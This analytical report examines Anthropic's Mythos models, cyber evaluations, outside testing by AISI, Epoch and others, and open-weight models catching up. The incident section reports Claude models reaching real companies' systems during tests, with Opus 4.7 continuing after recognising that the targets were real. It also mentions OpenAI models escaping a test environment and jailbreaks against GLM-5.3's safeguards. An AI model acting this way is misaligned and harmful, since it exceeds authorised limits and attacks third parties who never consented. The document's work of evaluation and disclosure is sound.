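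The August Risk Report revealed another unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily for coding and other work. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He thinks it could be specialised for internal work, or too dangerous to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains and never intends to release, which would mean that test results did not stop a launch.

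The pause announced on 30 November is closer to one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until its misuse filters improved. He also delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks, and said no incident had prompted these steps. He presents them as voluntary, so the company again held back without a rule requiring it to. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but thinks it does not go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

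### Objections and Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's disclosures show how judging its own products can go wrong. In the Mythos Preview system card, it admitted finding oversights late in its testing that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. It also said that its judgements relied increasingly on subjective impressions, because the model had saturated many of the tests that are easy to score. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month lapse that the company disclosed in August.

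Anthropic replies that it does not ask people to rely on its word alone. It commissions a yearly outside check on whether it has followed its procedures, lets staff report violations anonymously, and shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. It has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that, on the evidence in the February Risk Report alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. But that review was about automated AI research. A high cyber score does not trigger a compulsory review, so outside review is weakest in Cheng's own field. Anthropic accepts that third-party oversight of all frontier developers would be best, and Amodei now wants legislation that includes testing and auditing.

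Anthropic defends the loosening of the RSP by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. This is a serious argument, although Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". The best reply may be Anthropic's own statement in 2024 that specifying dangerous test results in advance helps to "avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards". Those pressures are much greater now. Amodei answers that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and the limits on Mythos Preview are some evidence for this. But the company was free to change course within weeks, and outsiders had no written standard for judging whether the new safeguards were good enough.

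Limited release also let one company choose whom to protect first. Fortune (2026) called this an unusual concentration of power. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic has limited staff and expertise and will miss some flaws, and a missed flaw in hospital or power grid software will harm people who had no say. Platformer added that thieves have a much stronger reason to steal such a model. Less than two weeks before the launch, Anthropic had accidentally exposed details of Mythos through a misconfigured publishing system, though no code or model weights leaked.

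Anthropic called Glasswing a starting point and never claimed that it could do the work alone. It donated to open-source foundations and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over. Fixes to shared software also protect people who never had access to the model. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access, which is fairer than waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still sets the conditions and decides who meets them.

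## What testing before release cannot show, and what outsiders add

### Checking a company's own findings

The case for restricting Mythos Preview rested on findings that few people outside Anthropic could check. The Frontier Red Team publishes much of its work on red.anthropic.com, which Anthropic describes as the home of the team's research on what the most advanced AI models mean for national security. Anthropic intends the site for policymakers, civil society and other researchers, and modelled it on the informal updates from two of its other research groups. This format lets the team publish on launch day, as it did for Mythos Preview, long before anyone else can repeat the work.

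The team has a good reason to leave out details, because attackers could use a full description of an unpatched flaw. Security researchers therefore normally tell the software's maintainers privately and publish the details later. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which Cheng co-signed, announced that Anthropic had published its own principles for doing this. The principles follow industry norms for now, but Ben Asher and colleagues warned that they may have to change as models improve. The practice works badly as a check when a model finds flaws faster than people can fix them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave technical details of only some of the flaws, and the hashes it published for others do not show that those reports were right.

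Critics have pressed this point harder than Cheng or his co-authors. They complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real) and that outsiders could trace few of the flaws in public records. Some called the announcement marketing. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic who had not used the model, bet that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say" (Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*).

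The missing rate matters because maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to investigate every false alarm. Red River's *How Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Could Change Cybersecurity*, a technology vendor's article, has since reported that independent reviewers confirmed more than 90% of the serious flaws found through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI found a less favorable result in curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, where Mythos Preview identified one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools, although he and the internet company Cloudflare both said it produced few false positives.

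In its June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI treated building exploits and finding flaws as separate questions. For exploits, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also attributed part of the dispute to some sceptics' reliance on tests of an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing members received in April.

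This is good evidence that the jump was real, though it is less independent than it looks. Epoch AI traces much of the jump to four sets of tests, and Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on three of them: ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench. Only the fourth, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was entirely outside Anthropic's control.

Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Better models could explain the rise, but so could Anthropic and OpenAI's sudden spending on the search. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The claim about exploits, which Cheng and colleagues stressed,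 is therefore better supported than the totals that drew the headlines.

### Practice targets and defended systems

Cheng and his co-authors acknowledge that their test targets are easier than real ones. In the Firefox post, they call the two exploits that Opus 4.6 built "crude" and say the complete browser would have stopped both.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about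 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network there, so the failure is poor evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

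AISI then received a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI concluded that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of the same model. A developer that keeps training a model after testing it therefore needs to test it again, even if the name stays the same.

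In both ranges, the model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests may also understate the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond. Until those ranges produce results, a bank with a competent security team can learn little from the current scores about its own risk.

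People who knew the software judged the findings in the Firefox work, which gave the team a different kind of check. Ben Asher and colleagues first asked Opus 4.6 to find known flaws in old versions of Firefox. It found many but might have remembered them from training, so the researchers had it search the current version. The model reported its first new flaw after 20 minutes. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it, and by the time they had submitted it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the model had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the program.

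Mozilla asked the team to submit all its findings in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. Over two weeks, the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports, which yielded 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025. It fixed most of the problems in the next version of the browser. Outsiders can at least see how many reports were sent and how many vulnerabilities they yielded, though the difference is not a fair measure of false positives because Mozilla had asked for unchecked crashes.

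Ben Asher and colleagues admit that they might miss something important about unfamiliar software and report a flaw that isn't one. Mozilla's staff could correct such mistakes and tell the team which reports were useful. They valued short test cases, detailed proofs-of-concept and suggested fixes. Mozilla's feedback is much stronger evidence than the team's own grading, but it covers only finding flaws in one program. Mozilla did not assess what an attacker could have done with those flaws.

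### What governments test

Some of the knowledge needed to judge a model is secret. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in company statements and has responded by letting governments do some of the testing.

The clearest case is nuclear weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, was testing Claude in a classified setting for knowledge about nuclear and radiological dangers. Government staff did the red teaming because the information was sensitive. Anthropic shared what it had learned from testing for other weapons risks, and the agency adapted it. The company's account includes no questions, answers or scores. This secrecy is hard to avoid, and although the people judging the answers don't work for Anthropic, the public has to rely on the agency's judgement as well as the company's.

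Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had equipment that Anthropic lacked, a simulated water treatment plant that it operates for the US government's cybersecurity agency. Its researchers built software that let Claude turn plain instructions into sequences of attacks. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks, though this estimate did not come from a timed contest with human experts. Defenders can then change their protections and run the same attack again. In one run, a tool the researchers had supplied failed, and Claude found another known way to get the same result. The work was done in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model than those of 2026. Both organisations have described the project publicly.

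The American and British testing institutes examine models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic itself decided which safety level Claude 3.7 Sonnet required, but said the institutes' tests of the model in 2025 helped it decide.

The institutes vary in how much they publish. AISI gave scores for Mythos Preview and described the weaknesses of its own tests. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published detailed assessments of downloadable Chinese models. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and capture-the-flag challenges, and later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. These results are valuable partly because a government ran the same benchmark that Anthropic had run on its own models.

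The institutes have no product to sell, which partly answers the charge that the red team has a conflict of interest. But because the arrangement is voluntary, they cannot insist on access. A tester can also easily end up publishing figures for a version that the developer has already improved, as AISI did with its first results for Mythos Preview.

### When tests reach real systems

Testers tell a model to break into something and often switch off its usual safeguards. If they also make a mistake in the set-up, the exercise can become a real attack.

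On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April.

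All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges in environments run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real in all four of its runs but carried on, obtaining login details and access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Its actions affected 15 real systems, including one at a security company it had not meant to attack. An unreleased research model stopped after working out that its target was real,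 though Anthropic wished it had stopped sooner. The company warns that three incidents are too few to prove that newer models behave better.

Nolan (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment. Anthropic says that they used a path people had left open, and that this was closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That fairly explains how the models reached the internet, but it is a weaker explanation of why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company's systems. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

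The delay in noticing the problem is at least as worrying. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed it before the July review, which Anthropic began only because a competitor had reported a problem. The two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and told the organisations four days later. It promised to monitor test records continuously, check its suppliers more rigorously, and hold test environments to the same security standard as its other systems. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, an AI evaluation organisation that would see all the transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the company temporarily halted training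 and made organisational changes.

These measures should prevent the same mistake, or at least reveal it within hours instead of months. But they do not remove the underlying tension between realism and safety. Cheng and colleagues had asked for more realistic tests in May, and Anthropic acknowledges that internet access makes a test both more realistic and more dangerous. The company published its account without named authors, so readers cannot infer Cheng's own view of the incidents from it.

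### How quickly findings go out of date

In the Firefox post of 6 March 2026, Cheng and his co-authors wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage. They added that this gap was unlikely to last very long. As far as the public knew, it lasted 32 days, until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Anthropic staff had been able to use an early version since 24 February, so the claim that defenders had the advantage may have been out of date when the post appeared. Ben Asher and colleagues may not yet have known what the new model could do.

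AISI has tried to measure how fast models are improving by estimating how long a human expert would need for each of its narrower tasks, then working out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, so AISI could no longer tell where the model's limit was.

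A finding about one company's model also loses value when other developers catch up, especially if they release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it unobserved and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump Mythos Preview made.

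A forecast from May 2026 was that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or November at the earliest. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

The red team published its assessment on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post that Cheng did not sign. The team wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". It found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team also noted that defenders could benefit from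 GLM-5.3.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a free competitor as dangerous, so the outside evidence matters here. It is mixed:

- CAISI, as Fasano and colleagues report, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had assessed.
- Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language article, gives 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.
- Z.ai's own figures, in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put it level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym but well behind on ExploitBench, at 54.4% against 78.0%.
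- Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model but still behind the leaders (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, places it where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

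If "Mythos-level" means able to build complete exploits without help, the forecast was at least two months too slow. If it means equal to Mythos Preview in every respect, GLM-5.3 probably fell a little short. The difference may not matter much to someone who has to install patches. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This result supports the warning in the N-day post that Cheng co-signed, and it comes from outside Anthropic, using a model that anyone can download.

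Blanco also reports an objection from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which Lambert thinks weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which tools an attacker used. Victims may not even know they were attacked, as Anthropic found when it contacted the organisations its own models had broken into.
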